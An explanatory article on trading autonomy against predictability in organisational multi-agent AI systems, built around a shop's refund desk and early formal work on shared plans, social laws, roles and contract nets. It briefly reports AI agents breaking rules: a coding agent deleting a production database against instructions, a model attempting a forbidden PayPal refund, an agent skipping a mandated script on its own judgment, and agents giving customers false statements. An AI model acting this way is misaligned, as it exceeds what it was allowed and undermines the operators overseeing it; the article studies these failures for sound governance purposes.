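# Autonomy and predictability in multi-agent AI systems used by organisations

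## What autonomy and predictability mean in a system of agents

An AI agent is software that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out, and then repeats the process, taking the outcome into account. Since 2023, the component that chooses the action has usually been a large language model connected to tools such as a database search, an email account or a payment service. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that work on shared or linked tasks and affect each other's results. Organisations use agents for customer service, software development, research and office administration, partly because an agent can work out how to do a task that nobody has broken into steps. They also need to know in advance, at least roughly, what the agents will do with customers' money and data. How far these two aims conflict depends a good deal on what "autonomy" and "predictability"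 mean.

A shop might handle complaints with three agents. A reading agent takes the customer's message and briefly summarises what went wrong. A deciding agent looks up the order and the refund policy, then decides whether to refund and how much. A paying agent sends the money. Each has a role, a named position that fixes its tasks, duties and powers. A protocol is a rule for who may send what to whom, and in what order. The shop's protocol might allow the paying agent to accept instructions only from the deciding agent, and only as a form with an order number and an amount.

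The shop can connect the three agents in several ways. The simplest is for each agent to pass its output to the next. A fourth agent, an orchestrator, can instead divide up the task, assign the parts and combine or check the results. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists both patterns and adds a looser one, the swarm, in which agents work at the same time and hand over to each other when needed. In a workflow, by contrast, people fix the sequence of steps in advance, and a model only carries out individual steps, such as summarising the complaint. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts software as an agent only if it can look at the outcome of its last action and change course. According to IMDA, most company systems combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

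### Two kinds of freedom

People who call an agent "autonomous" may mean that it can do a great deal, or that nobody is supervising it. An agent's action space is everything it can do with its tools, permissions and connections. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without approval or direction from a person or another agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use "agency" to mean roughly the same thing as action space. They describe an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. It has high autonomy and a tiny action space. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user has a large action space and low autonomy.

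The paying agent could be set up either way. Suppose the shop connects it to the company's bank account and lets it prepare a transfer of any sum to anyone, but a clerk has to release each transfer. The agent has a huge action space but can't complete a payment on its own. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this arrangement a "supertool" and think it workable even under strict compliance rules, since a person triggers every step. Suppose instead that the shop removes the clerk and replaces the bank access with a single function, which refunds the price of an order to the card that paid for it. The agent decides when to call the function, how to work through the queue and whether to wait for a missing document. Nobody supervises it, but the worst it can do is refund somebody who had no claim.

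Whether people approve an agent's actions is also separate from how closely the agent is directed. IMDA makes autonomy depend on both how much people are involved and how detailed the agent's instructions are. An agent that works through a detailed procedure overnight, for example, has no supervisor but very little discretion. Direction can also come from another agent. If the paying agent pays whatever amount the deciding agent sends, it has hardly any autonomy, even though no human took part. *Agility and adaptive autonomy in networked organizations* (2010) defines an agent's autonomy by how much other agents influence its decisions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that there is no agreed scale for autonomy.

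Safin and Balta argue that action space and autonomy are distinct but constrain each other in practice. An agent that works alone should have a smaller action space, because people will correct fewer of its errors. They grade action space on five levels and put payments on the highest because they are hard to undo. A draft that a caseworker can still amend is one level lower. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval does not make a bank transfer easier to recall.

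### What there is to foresee

Predictability is how well the organisation can foresee what an agent will do, and different people need to foresee different parts of it. A customer mostly cares about the result, including whether a refund will come and whether the next person with the same complaint would get one too. An auditor needs to know the steps, because an agent may refund the right amount without checking the customer's identity. The manager responsible for refunds wants to know what the agent will never do, whatever the complaint says, such as pay more than $500 or send money to a stranger's account. The bookkeeper who reconciles the payments needs to know in which cases the system will fail, so they can check those first.

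An agent can follow the wrong process and still produce the right result, with no sign of the error in that result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure that requires the agent to confirm eligibility before moving money. The simulated payment tool, like a real one, pays even if the agent skips this check. If the order qualifies for a full refund, the amount is still correct and the reply to the customer is identical to the one in a correct run. Mohammadi gave only the request and the reply to a model judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. When planted faults left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they were made from. Given the full record and told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 such faults and none of 100 correct runs.

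Experiments with planted faults don't measure how common such omissions are. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026) tested three models on simulated airline and retail customer service. Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 27% to 78% contained a broken rule or a false or careless statement to the customer. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

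An agent can also respect a limit but skip a required step. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the output of a support agent that may refund up to $500 and receives a claim for $899. The agent correctly passed the claim to a billing administrator, but it skipped the customer-retention script that its instructions told it to run first, on the grounds that the script was unfair to someone who had paid for a broken feature. A manager worried about large refunds would accept this run, but an auditor would object to the skipped step.

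Failures are probably the hardest thing to foresee, since the system may give no sign of them. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops for a person at a set step, from escalation, where the agent stops when it judges that it should not go on alone. Escalation takes up less of people's time, but it works only if the agent can recognise when to stop. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, wrote 60 office tasks in which the agent had no access to the fact that made an action forbidden. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder contains a file that only HR and managers may see. Each of five models broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the tasks. The tasks were designed to elicit violations, so the rate does not show how often agents break rules in ordinary work, but the same kind of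 failure can occur wherever an agent cannot see a relevant fact. At the refund desk, the deciding agent could miss a fraud warning because it is in a database the agent cannot query.

### Twenty steps in a row

Small errors add up even when the agents can see everything they need. Suppose the three agents take 20 steps between them to settle a complaint, and each step goes right 98% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 go right is

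$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67,$$

so about one complaint in three goes wrong somewhere. To get 95% of complaints through without an error, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

How much the independence assumption matters depends on what the 98% measures. If it is the success rate of a step whose inputs are all correct, the 67% needs no such assumption, because the chance that every step succeeds is the product of those rates. An early error that spoils later steps then makes the failure worse but no more frequent, as in IMDA's example of an invented stock figure that leads to later orders for far too much or too little. If 98% is instead each step's overall success rate, the result depends on how errors cluster. The share of complaints handled without any error can then range from 60%, if no two errors fall on the same complaint, to 98%, if the same difficult complaints cause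 the errors at every step.

Some evidence suggests that failures cluster, at least across repeated attempts at the same task. In the retail tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs. If its failures had been independent from one attempt to the next, it would have succeeded at all four attempts on about 39% of tasks, but it did so on 58%. Some tasks are hard for the model, which helps a manager, who can learn which complaints to send to a person. But clusters can also be very large, because agents run from one specification all share its flaws, as Reid and colleagues note. A shop with 1,000 complaints a day and independent errors in 2% of them gets about 20 bad cases daily, and can hire people to handle them. A flaw that has no effect for 49 days and then spoils all 1,000 cases on the fiftieth would produce the same average.

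If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then repairs them, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2% and about 96% of complaints pass through every step without a failure. The checker has to make different mistakes from the agent, though, and asking one model several times may add little. When Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the step-checking judge, the vote caught 84% of all planted faults, compared with 86% for a single answer.

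Agents can cause a failure together even when each works as designed. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. The first agent may promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks. Testing each agent separately would miss this conflict.

### Blocking, penalising and asking

Long before language models, researchers distinguished two ways to make a rule hold in a multi-agent system. Regimentation makes the forbidden action technically impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible but detects and penalises it. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) explains the difference with chess. A chess program accepts only legal moves, so nobody can move a rook like a bishop. On a physical board a player can, and a referee has to notice and order the move back. Enforcement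 therefore needs further rules, one that requires somebody to check and one that sets the response. At the refund desk, a payment service that rejects every transfer above $500 is an example of regimentation. An example of enforcement is a nightly check of payments against approvals, followed by recovering any unapproved payments and suspending the agent's access.

A language-model agent has no job or savings to lose, and Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not apply to it. Penalties therefore do not work on it as they would on the agents Grossi and colleagues had in mind, which weigh the gain from a violation against the sanction. Enforcement consists mostly of detection and repair by people who can change the agent or switch it off.

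An instruction in a prompt, the text that tells a model what to do, makes a violation less likely, by an amount that is hard to know in advance. It is neither regimentation nor enforcement. If the deciding agent's prompt contains "never refund more than $500", a larger refund is still possible, and the instruction does nothing to detect or respond to one. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a case in a simulated shop where the prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. When the customer asked for PayPal, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to pay by PayPal. The remedy was software that compares the payment methods before the transfer,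 which turns the rule into regimentation.

Baracaldo does not advise deleting such instructions. They help steer a model towards sensible plans, and no hard mechanism exists for a rule as vague as "do not flatter the user". Regimentation also has gaps. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) adds that software may be able to refuse a forbidden command but unable to prevent the forbidden state. The shop can block a second refund on an order but cannot stop the customer's bank from also reversing the card charge, which would give the customer the money twice.

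### The case for discretion

Even where a shop could block an action outright, it may be better not to, because people write rules with certain situations in mind and others arise. A rule that refunds go only to the original card fails when a customer has closed the card account. A workflow with no branch for closed cards stops there or keeps retrying the rejected payment. An agent with some discretion can notice the rejection, look for another verified account, and write to the customer. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, makes the same objection to regimentation, using the example of a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Grossi and colleagues add that making violations impossible can slow work down. A courier who had to wait while every recipient opened the parcel and confirmed its contents would be very slow, though they would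 never leave damaged goods behind.

The case for fixed procedures is about as good as the case for discretion. Once someone finds a fault in a procedure, one correction fixes every later case, while bad improvisations have to be found one by one. IMDA recommends written procedures for process-driven work because they improve consistency, and it lists greater autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely. Fraudsters can also exploit discretion over exceptions, because a request to pay by PayPal looks much the same whether the card is closed or the customer is a thief.

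*Agility and adaptive autonomy in networked organizations* calls the trade-off between coordinating a group and respecting its members' autonomy "inevitable". This is close to true by definition for the steps an agent takes, because if the agent is free to choose them, others cannot fully know them in advance. It is much less clear for results. Complaints differ, so a complaints desk that follows identical steps for all of them will pay some customers what they are owed but not others with an equally good claim. The agent may have to vary its steps to treat those customers alike.

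Hospitals allow emergency exceptions to their limits on access to records, which Baracaldo describes under the usual name, "break the glass". A doctor in the emergency room may open the chart of a patient not assigned to her, because the patient could die if she were refused access. Rules set out who may use the exception and when. A refund desk could have a similar exception. The deciding agent could pay more than $500 only in listed circumstances, and a manager would read every such case the next morning.

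## Early formal treatments: shared plans and social laws

Decades before language models existed, researchers were studying how free agents should be to change their plans. Their agents tracked simulated vehicles or moved around a grid, so the researchers could state exactly what each agent could rely on the others to do. In one approach, from the late 1980s, agents tell each other their plans and revise them as they work. In another, from the early 1990s, a designer forbids certain actions before the agents start.

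### Two agents and one aircraft

Durfee and Lesser (1988), in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, describe coordination as a balance in which an agent has to be predictable enough for others to plan around it but responsive enough to deal with surprises. They studied this balance in a simulated network of agents that track vehicles from sensor readings.

Lesser (1991), in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving*, gives an example with two agents, A and B, whose acoustic sensors cover overlapping regions. An aircraft flies from A's region into B's. A's sensor detects it at times 1 to 3 and misses it at times 4 and 5, but picks up echoes of its sound from time 4 to time 7. On its own, A would join the real signals to the echoes and conclude that the whole track was an echo. B has readings of the aircraft from time 5 to time 10. Once B sends its part of the track, A can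 infer that its own sensor missed two readings and that the echoes came from the aircraft.

A and B therefore need each other's results, but they can easily duplicate or delay each other's work. If both analyse the overlap, one of them may be doing unnecessary work. If B starts at the far end of its region, A has to wait for the one piece it needs. Lesser lists late results, duplicated results and idle agents among the ways poor cooperation slows such a network.

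Durfee and Lesser proposed partial global planning to avoid this. Each agent plans its own work and sends the others a summary of what it is working on, what results it expects and roughly how long the work will take. The agents combine these summaries into partial global plans, which specify what they will do together and what they will pass to one another. Under one such plan, B might analyse the overlap first and send A the result at time 20, while A works on the rest of its region. The plans are partial because they cover only the agents and tasks that affect each other. Lesser adds that the summaries have to be fairly accurate, and that each agent has to be able to recover from some bad coordination decisions, because its picture of the others may be incomplete or out of date.

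### When a delay is worth announcing

Plans start to go out of date as soon as the work begins, for example because a noisy signal takes longer to interpret than expected. An agent whose plan has changed must decide whether to reopen the shared plan or carry on with one that is slightly wrong. Reopening it takes effort because the sender has to select and package the information, as Lesser points out, and the receiver has to fit it into what it already knows. Durfee and Lesser's agents do not announce deviations that fall within a set tolerance, so the other agents keep to the plan they have.

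Suppose B has announced its track for time 20, with a tolerance of 3, and A has arranged to be free at that time. If A hears about a delay beforehand, it can fill the gap with other work, and otherwise it sits idle. Revising the plan costs each of the two agents 1.5 units of working time, or 3 units in all. If B finishes at 22, it is within the tolerance and sends no warning. A loses 2 units waiting, which is less than a revision would have cost. If B is going to finish at 25, it announces the new time as soon as it can foresee the delay. The agents then spend 3 units on the revision, and A avoids a wait of 5. Other tolerances would change the working time lost as follows:

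| Tolerance | B finishes at 22 | B finishes at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 units, on revising the plan | 3 units, on revising the plan |
| 3 | 2 units, on waiting | 3 units, on revising the plan |
| 6 | 2 units, on waiting | 5 units, on waiting |

With a tolerance of 1, the agents spend 3 units to avoid a wait of 2. With a tolerance of 6, A sits idle for 5 units because B sends no message. A tolerance of 3 works best here because it equals the number of units a revision takes, which depends on how many agents share the plan. If ten agents each had to spend 1.5 units updating it, a revision would take 15 units in total. If A were still the only one waiting, the agents would then lose fewer units if B announced nothing, even when it finished at 25.

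A wide tolerance makes the plan more predictable but the time of B's result less predictable. With a tolerance of 3, A can count on getting the track between 17 and 23 unless it hears otherwise. A tolerance of 1 narrows this to between 19 and 21, but A must then be ready for the plan to change more often.

A tight tolerance causes frequent revisions when estimates fluctuate. Suppose B's expected finishing time moves from 20 to 22, then to 19, then to 23, and finally to 21, which is correct. With a tolerance of 1, B makes four announcements and the agents spend 12 units on revisions. With a tolerance of 3, B makes none, and A waits for 1 unit.

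Durfee and Lesser's experiments compared different balances of this kind, and *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) summarises the results. A wider tolerance kept the plan stable, but coordination became less precise because the plan no longer matched the details of what the agents were doing. The less responsive setting could still be the better choice, since responsiveness took extra communication and computation and caused delays. In one case it remained better even when the researchers disregarded this overhead, because the more responsive agents changed their plan on every cycle and so kept backtracking unnecessarily.

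That was a single case in a simulation, but Lesser and Corkill cite similar findings from other problems. Agents that controlled traffic lights, each adjusting to its neighbours, did better when they limited the size of each change or made changes less often. In another system, agents searching for a joint solution to a set of constraints did better when they deliberately delayed their messages. This is probably because agents that all react at once are responding to a situation their neighbours are already changing. Slower updates give groups of agents time to settle on partial solutions that fit together. Lesser and Corkill knew of no formal theory that explained these effects in detail.

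They also doubt that elaborate coordination is always worthwhile. In their experience, simple strategies work well when agents have very little or very much to do, or when their behaviour varies greatly. Complex strategies are useful at intermediate workloads, or when agents are predictable enough for a detailed plan to hold.

### Forbidding actions in advance

If agents settle every conflict as it comes up, they may have to negotiate at every step or may overwhelm whoever arbitrates between them. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, raised this problem with a Stanford project in mind that aimed to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. A single programmer could in principle write the code for all the robots, but would have to think through every possible interaction and would not want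 to do it again each time a robot joined or left.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws as a middle course between central control and case-by-case negotiation. One example is a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path. Each programmer designs robots to follow the rule and can assume that the other programmers do too. This prevents head-on collisions without the robots exchanging messages.

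Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs $(a, \varphi)$, where $a$ is an action and $\varphi$ is a condition. Each pair is a rule that forbids action $a$ in any state where $\varphi$ holds. For example, a robot may not enter a junction if another robot reached its edge first. Agents may do anything that the law does not forbid. They had published a preliminary report on the subject, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992).

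A law that forbade all movement would prevent collisions, but it would also stop robots from reaching their goals. The designer therefore picks a set of "focal states", the situations that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, express the condition in terms of strategies, which settle what an agent will do in each situation it may meet. Take two agents, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the strategies that the law leaves open to each. Let $G_1$ be the goals that the first agent might have. The law serves the first agent if

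$$\forall g \in G_1 \;\; \exists s_1 \in L_1 \;\; \forall s_2 \in L_2 : \; (s_1, s_2) \text{ achieves } g.$$

The same must hold for the second agent, and every lawful pair of strategies must also meet the safety goals, such as avoiding collisions. The order of the quantifiers matters because the first agent must have a single strategy that works against everything the second may lawfully do. If it needed a different strategy for each of the second's choices, it would have to find out what the second was planning, and the two would again have to exchange messages.

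At the refund desk, the rule that refunds may go only to the original card fails this test because some customers' card accounts are closed. A rule that allows refunds to any account verified in the customer's name would pass, provided every customer has one.

A stricter law leaves each agent fewer plans to choose from, but it makes the remaining plans more reliable because it also binds the other agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of a car turning left at an intersection. A driver who knows nothing about the other drivers risks a collision, but under suitable traffic rules the driver can count on completing the turn. Losing some freedom can therefore increase what an agent can reliably achieve.

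### Robots on a grid

The main example in Shoham and Tennenholtz is a grid with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Robots collide if they occupy the same cell. The robots receive destinations at random times, and no robot knows where the others are going.

The simplest law works even for robots without sensors. Every robot must keep moving along the same closed route through every cell. The route runs up the right-hand column and then back and forth across the rest of the grid, row by row, to the bottom. The robots all move at the same speed, so none catches up with another. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, however, the route is 10,000 cells long, and a robot that has to visit the cell directly behind it needs 9,999 steps. Anyone who knows a robot's current position can calculate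 its position at any later time, and the law leaves the robot's programmer no decisions to make.

Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do much better, although an ordinary give-way rule isn't enough. If four robots reach a crossing from four sides and each gives way to the one on its right, none will ever move. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead lay a network of one-way streets over the grid, with the direction alternating from one street to the next. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it waits for a set period, then plans a route that passes through its destination and reaches the path out in an exact number of steps.

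The guarantee for this law assumes far fewer robots than rows. A robot that would need $t$ steps on an empty grid can always reach its destination within

$$t + 2n + o(n)$$

steps, where $o(n)$ stands for an amount that becomes negligible compared with $n$ as the grid grows. On a large grid, a trip of $n$ steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would if the robot were alone. Over long distances the robot uses hardly any extra energy, because it can switch off its engine while it waits. If starting again after a stop costs little, the law can do without the long waits. Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that robots which accelerate quickly and cheaply might be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

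Their law leaves the programmers real decisions to make. A robot with several destinations can choose the order in which to visit them, for reasons unknown to the law's designer and the other robots. Crowding reduces this freedom. When the number of robots grows in proportion to the number of rows, Shoham and Tennenholtz use a law that sends all the robots round the grid on the same circuit. This law guarantees that a robot reaches any one destination within $4n$ steps, but a robot with several destinations may need more than one lap.

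### How hard it is to find a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer, given a description of the agents' states, actions and focal states, could derive a useful law or report that none exists. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the number of states.

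The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a problem about laws. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not z", is true. Each clause becomes a step the agent must take, with one possible action for each of its three terms. The action for "x" moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action for "not x". Forbidding an action may therefore let the agent advance at one step but stop it at another, just as making x true may satisfy one clause but leave another unsatisfied. A useful law exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

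This result is about the worst case, and the designer has to find the law only once, before the agents start. But the number of states can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a complaint give $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million.

Finding a useful law takes only polynomial time if an agent's state consists of separate components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. The twenty facts about a complaint could be components of this kind. A company that wants to be able to check its rules would probably do well to keep them separate, so that the limit on payments, for example, does not depend on the rules about who may read a customer's file.

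Shoham and Tennenholtz also found a polynomial method for agents that have few possible transitions in each state, provided that there are few focal states, the plans are short, and each plan leads through the same sequence of states every time. If any of these three conditions is dropped, the problem becomes NP-complete again. The last condition rules out agents whose plans only work by adapting to uncertain outcomes.

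### Forbidding no more than necessary

A system may have many useful laws, and some forbid far more than others. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz consider vehicles moving around a ring of stations in a factory. A law that makes every vehicle always move clockwise is useful, since no two vehicles collide and each can reach every station. But on a ring of 12 stations, a vehicle that needs the station directly behind it must take 11 steps, even if the rest of the ring is almost empty.

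*Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) calls a useful law minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Suppose the refund desk must not issue any refund above $500 without a manager's consent. A law that requires consent for every refund achieves this, as long as the managers always answer. A law that requires consent only above $500 achieves the same with fewer restrictions. According to the paper, a minimal law gives an agent as much freedom as possible to change its behaviour when its abilities or objectives change, without interfering with other agents.

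Giving agents more freedom by removing restrictions can stop others from reaching their goals. If the vehicles on the ring could rest for as long as they liked, one could occupy a station forever and block another that needed it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that relaxing a given law by removing constraints is NP-hard. A system may also have several minimal laws. Keeping to the right and keeping to the left both prevent head-on collisions, and neither forbids less than the other, so the designer needs some other reason to choose.

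Fitoussi and Tennenholtz do not recommend minimal laws for every system. Where flexibility matters little, a designer may prefer to leave the agents hardly any choice. A designer may also want a simple law that agents with limited abilities can follow. The clockwise rule requires no knowledge of the other vehicles, but if the law let vehicles turn back when the way was clear, they would have to detect whether it was clear.

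How strict the law should be depends partly on what the organisation needs to foresee. A minimal law and a stricter one can give the same guarantees about collisions and reaching destinations, but the minimal law allows more ways of getting there. The minimal law would suit a manager who cares only about limits and results, while an auditor who has to know the steps in advance might reasonably prefer the clockwise rule, despite its detours.

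### What language models do not guarantee

Shared plans can cope with surprises that no designer foresaw, because the agents revise them when a sensor fails or a task takes too long. However, what one agent knows about another may change with the next message. A social law stays the same throughout the work, and an agent can rely on it even with agents it has never exchanged a message with. But if the designer overlooked a case, the agents cannot amend the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted laws that would make negotiation and a central coordinator less necessary, though they did not argue against either. A refund desk could similarly combine a fixed limit on payments with a work schedule that the agents keep revising.

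Partial global planning depends on agents describing their future work fairly accurately. A language model writes its plan as text, and nothing forces its later actions to match. It may announce that it will check a customer's eligibility and then pay without checking. The tolerance also works only if the agent notices that it has departed from the plan, and escalation has the same weakness. Ordinary software around the agent can measure and report a delay, but detecting that the agent has misunderstood the task is much harder. Lesser and Corkill's observations suggest that a detailed shared schedule may not be worth the effort if running times vary widely.

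Social laws depend on agents obeying them. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents would, and left open how vulnerable the system would be if some did not. It would be very vulnerable under their simplest traffic law, because the robots have no sensors, so if one stops, the next one along the route runs into it. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that when agents have different designers, some laws might be irrational for an agent to follow. With language models, obedience is uncertain even if one company designs all the agents, as the attempted PayPal refund in the simulated shop showed. Regimentation removes the need to assume obedience, but only for the rules it covers.

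An agent that tries to obey may also be unable to tell when a rule applies. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz mention that a failed sensor or a lack of access to the state can lead an agent to break the law, but leave the problem for later work. Agents in Wu and Gong's office tasks face the same problem.

The formal model also requires a list of the possible actions. A robot on the grid has at most five, since it can move in four directions or stay put. A language-model agent with an email account can write almost anything to a customer, including a promise of money, which rules about payments don't cover. A company can list the tools an agent may call and limit the amounts it may pay, but it can't list every sentence the agent might write.

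Even a perfectly enforced law would not ensure that the agents do good work. A useful law guarantees that a lawful plan exists, but Shoham and Tennenholtz left it to each robot's programmer to find one. An agent at the refund desk might have a lawful way to pay a customer but never find it. To learn how often this happens, the company has to run the agents on real or simulated complaints.

The assumption that every agent follows the same law is easier to give up. Shoham and Tennenholtz made it for convenience and noted that their approach did not depend on it. The refund desk already has different rules for different agents, since only the paying agent may send money, and role-based organisation takes this further.

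## Roles and authority: an experiment with a teaching timetable

A social law limits what agents may do, but it need not specify which agents interact. Around 2000, the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings argued that much of the uncertainty in a multi-agent system comes from these interactions. An autonomous agent decides as it runs what it needs help with, whom to ask and when. The agent it asks may agree, refuse or bargain. In Jennings's words, "the patterns and the outcomes of the interactions are inherently unpredictable". Predicting the whole system's behaviour from a description of its parts is also very hard, because the agents may together produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

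Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *From Agents to Organizations*, built on this argument but put it more strongly, writing that such emergent behaviour was highly likely and unwanted. Jennings had called it only a strong possibility and noted that it can be welcome, for example in a simulated market, where it makes the model more realistic. Jennings also limited the argument to the general case. In a particular system, designers can choose protocols whose properties they can analyse, fix the organisation in advance, or restrict how the agents deal with each other. These measures make the system more predictable, but Jennings warned that they also remove some of what makes agents useful.

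### Who may talk to whom

Ferber and colleagues proposed the Agent-Group-Role model, a deliberately minimal way to set an organisation's structure in advance. An agent may be as simple as an ant or as clever as a person. A group is a set of agents with something in common, such as a shared task, and each role belongs to a particular group. Every agent has a role in at least one group. It may hold several roles and share a role with other agents.

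The rule that does most to narrow the agents' dealings concerns messages:

$$x \text{ sends a message to } y \;\Rightarrow\; \exists g : x \in g \text{ and } y \in g.$$

Two agents can communicate only if they share a group. At the refund desk, the reading and deciding agents could form one group, and the deciding and paying agents another. The reading agent, which handles whatever text customers send, then cannot message the paying agent directly. A role defined only in a language model's prompt would not block such messages. But the deciding agent belongs to both groups, so a customer who misleads it can still affect the payment.

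A designer first chooses the groups and their roles, then the links between roles. Holding one role may automatically confer another, as when a region's delegate also sits in a national assembly. One role may also require another, so that only a researcher in a laboratory can become its director. An outsider cannot send a message to a group it does not belong to, so it cannot ask the group directly for admission. Ferber and colleagues solve this with an entrance group, which anyone may join as a candidate. A gatekeeper there checks the candidate and issues an authorisation for the main group.

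The model specifies what the organisation expects of a role but not how to carry it out. Two deciding agents with the same role could therefore decide the same complaint differently. The manager can foresee which agents will communicate, but not what they will write to each other.

### Bidding for work

A protocol can limit what agents can say to each other. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to share out tasks by bidding. A computer with a task to give away acts as manager and announces it, with a brief description of the task, who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Eligible computers compare the announcements they have received and may bid on one. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract, and the contractor does the work and reports the result. A contractor can also become a manager by splitting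 its task and announcing the parts.

In Smith's example, managers and bidders choose each other, each by their own criteria. A computer without sensors needs signals from vehicles in its area, so it acts as a manager and announces the task to computers that have sensors there. Each of these bids to the nearest manager, since communication over a short distance is more reliable, and does so just before that manager's deadline. One bidder gives its position and lists three sensors. To get good coverage of the area and a mix of sensor types, the manager awards this bidder a contract for two of the three.

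The order of the messages is fixed, but the winner and the starting time are not. The starting time varies because bids are binding and a computer that wins several contracts works through them in a queue. Bidding also creates traffic. In the later standard version, if a manager calls for proposals from $n$ agents and all of them bid, the exchange takes $3n + 1$ messages: $n$ calls, $n$ proposals, $n$ acceptances or rejections, and a final report. That makes 10 messages for three agents and 301 for a hundred.

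Smith lets the manager skip the bidding and send the contract directly if it has already identified the computer to use. The recipient may still refuse and give a reason. The request protocol published by FIPA, a standards body for agent software, also lets the recipient accept or refuse.

In *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Picard, Hübner and colleagues describe a spectrum from systems that adapt freely to systems that a designer can fully check. They class the contract net with designs in which agents form their own patterns of cooperation, and Agent-Group-Role with designs that have an explicit organisation. An explicit organisation is easier to check, but its designer has to anticipate the changes it will need. Picard and colleagues add that a school's actual organisation may differ from the one in its documents.

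### Four teachers and 29 sessions

*The Impact of the Organization on the Autonomy of Agents* (Tamrabet, Nessah and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas in a program that finds teachers for course sessions. The agents are conventional Java programs, not language models. Teacher T1 can teach all three computing courses, T2 can teach two of them, and T3 and T4 can teach one mathematics course each.

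| Course | Qualified teachers | Sessions for IT | Sessions for Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract data types | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Operating systems | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Networks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Algebra | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Analysis | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the version without an organisation, the teachers themselves watch for new sessions. A teacher who notices one takes it if they are free and it is in a course they can teach. Otherwise, they start a contract net to find somebody else. If everyone is busy, the other teachers offer the nearest times they could manage, and the teacher who started the search picks the least busy one. No teacher may exceed a maximum number of hours.

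The other version has an IT department with T1 and T2 and a Mathematics department with T3 and T4. Each department also has another agent as its head, and only the heads watch for new sessions. A head offers a session to its own qualified teachers through the same bidding process. If they all decline, it assigns the session to one of them anyway. If nobody in the department can teach the course, the head asks the other head, which may look for a teacher in its own department but does not assign the session to one who declines.

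The power to overrule goes beyond both Smith's direct contract and the FIPA request. Because of it, one can predict without an experiment that a session in one of the department's own courses will always get a teacher, as long as teachers obey. That covers 19 of the 29 sessions, 11 in IT and 8 in Mathematics. A refusal stands for the other ten, which are the six computing sessions that Mathematics needs and the four mathematics sessions that IT needs. Tamrabet and colleagues do not explain whether a head may also override the limit on working hours. If not, even the 19 sessions are not certain to get a teacher.

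### What the metrics count

Tamrabet and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to work without outside intervention or control, and measure it with seven metrics. One of them is service wealth, an agent's share of all the services on offer:

$$SW(A) = \frac{\text{services that } A \text{ provides}}{\text{services that all agents provide}}.$$

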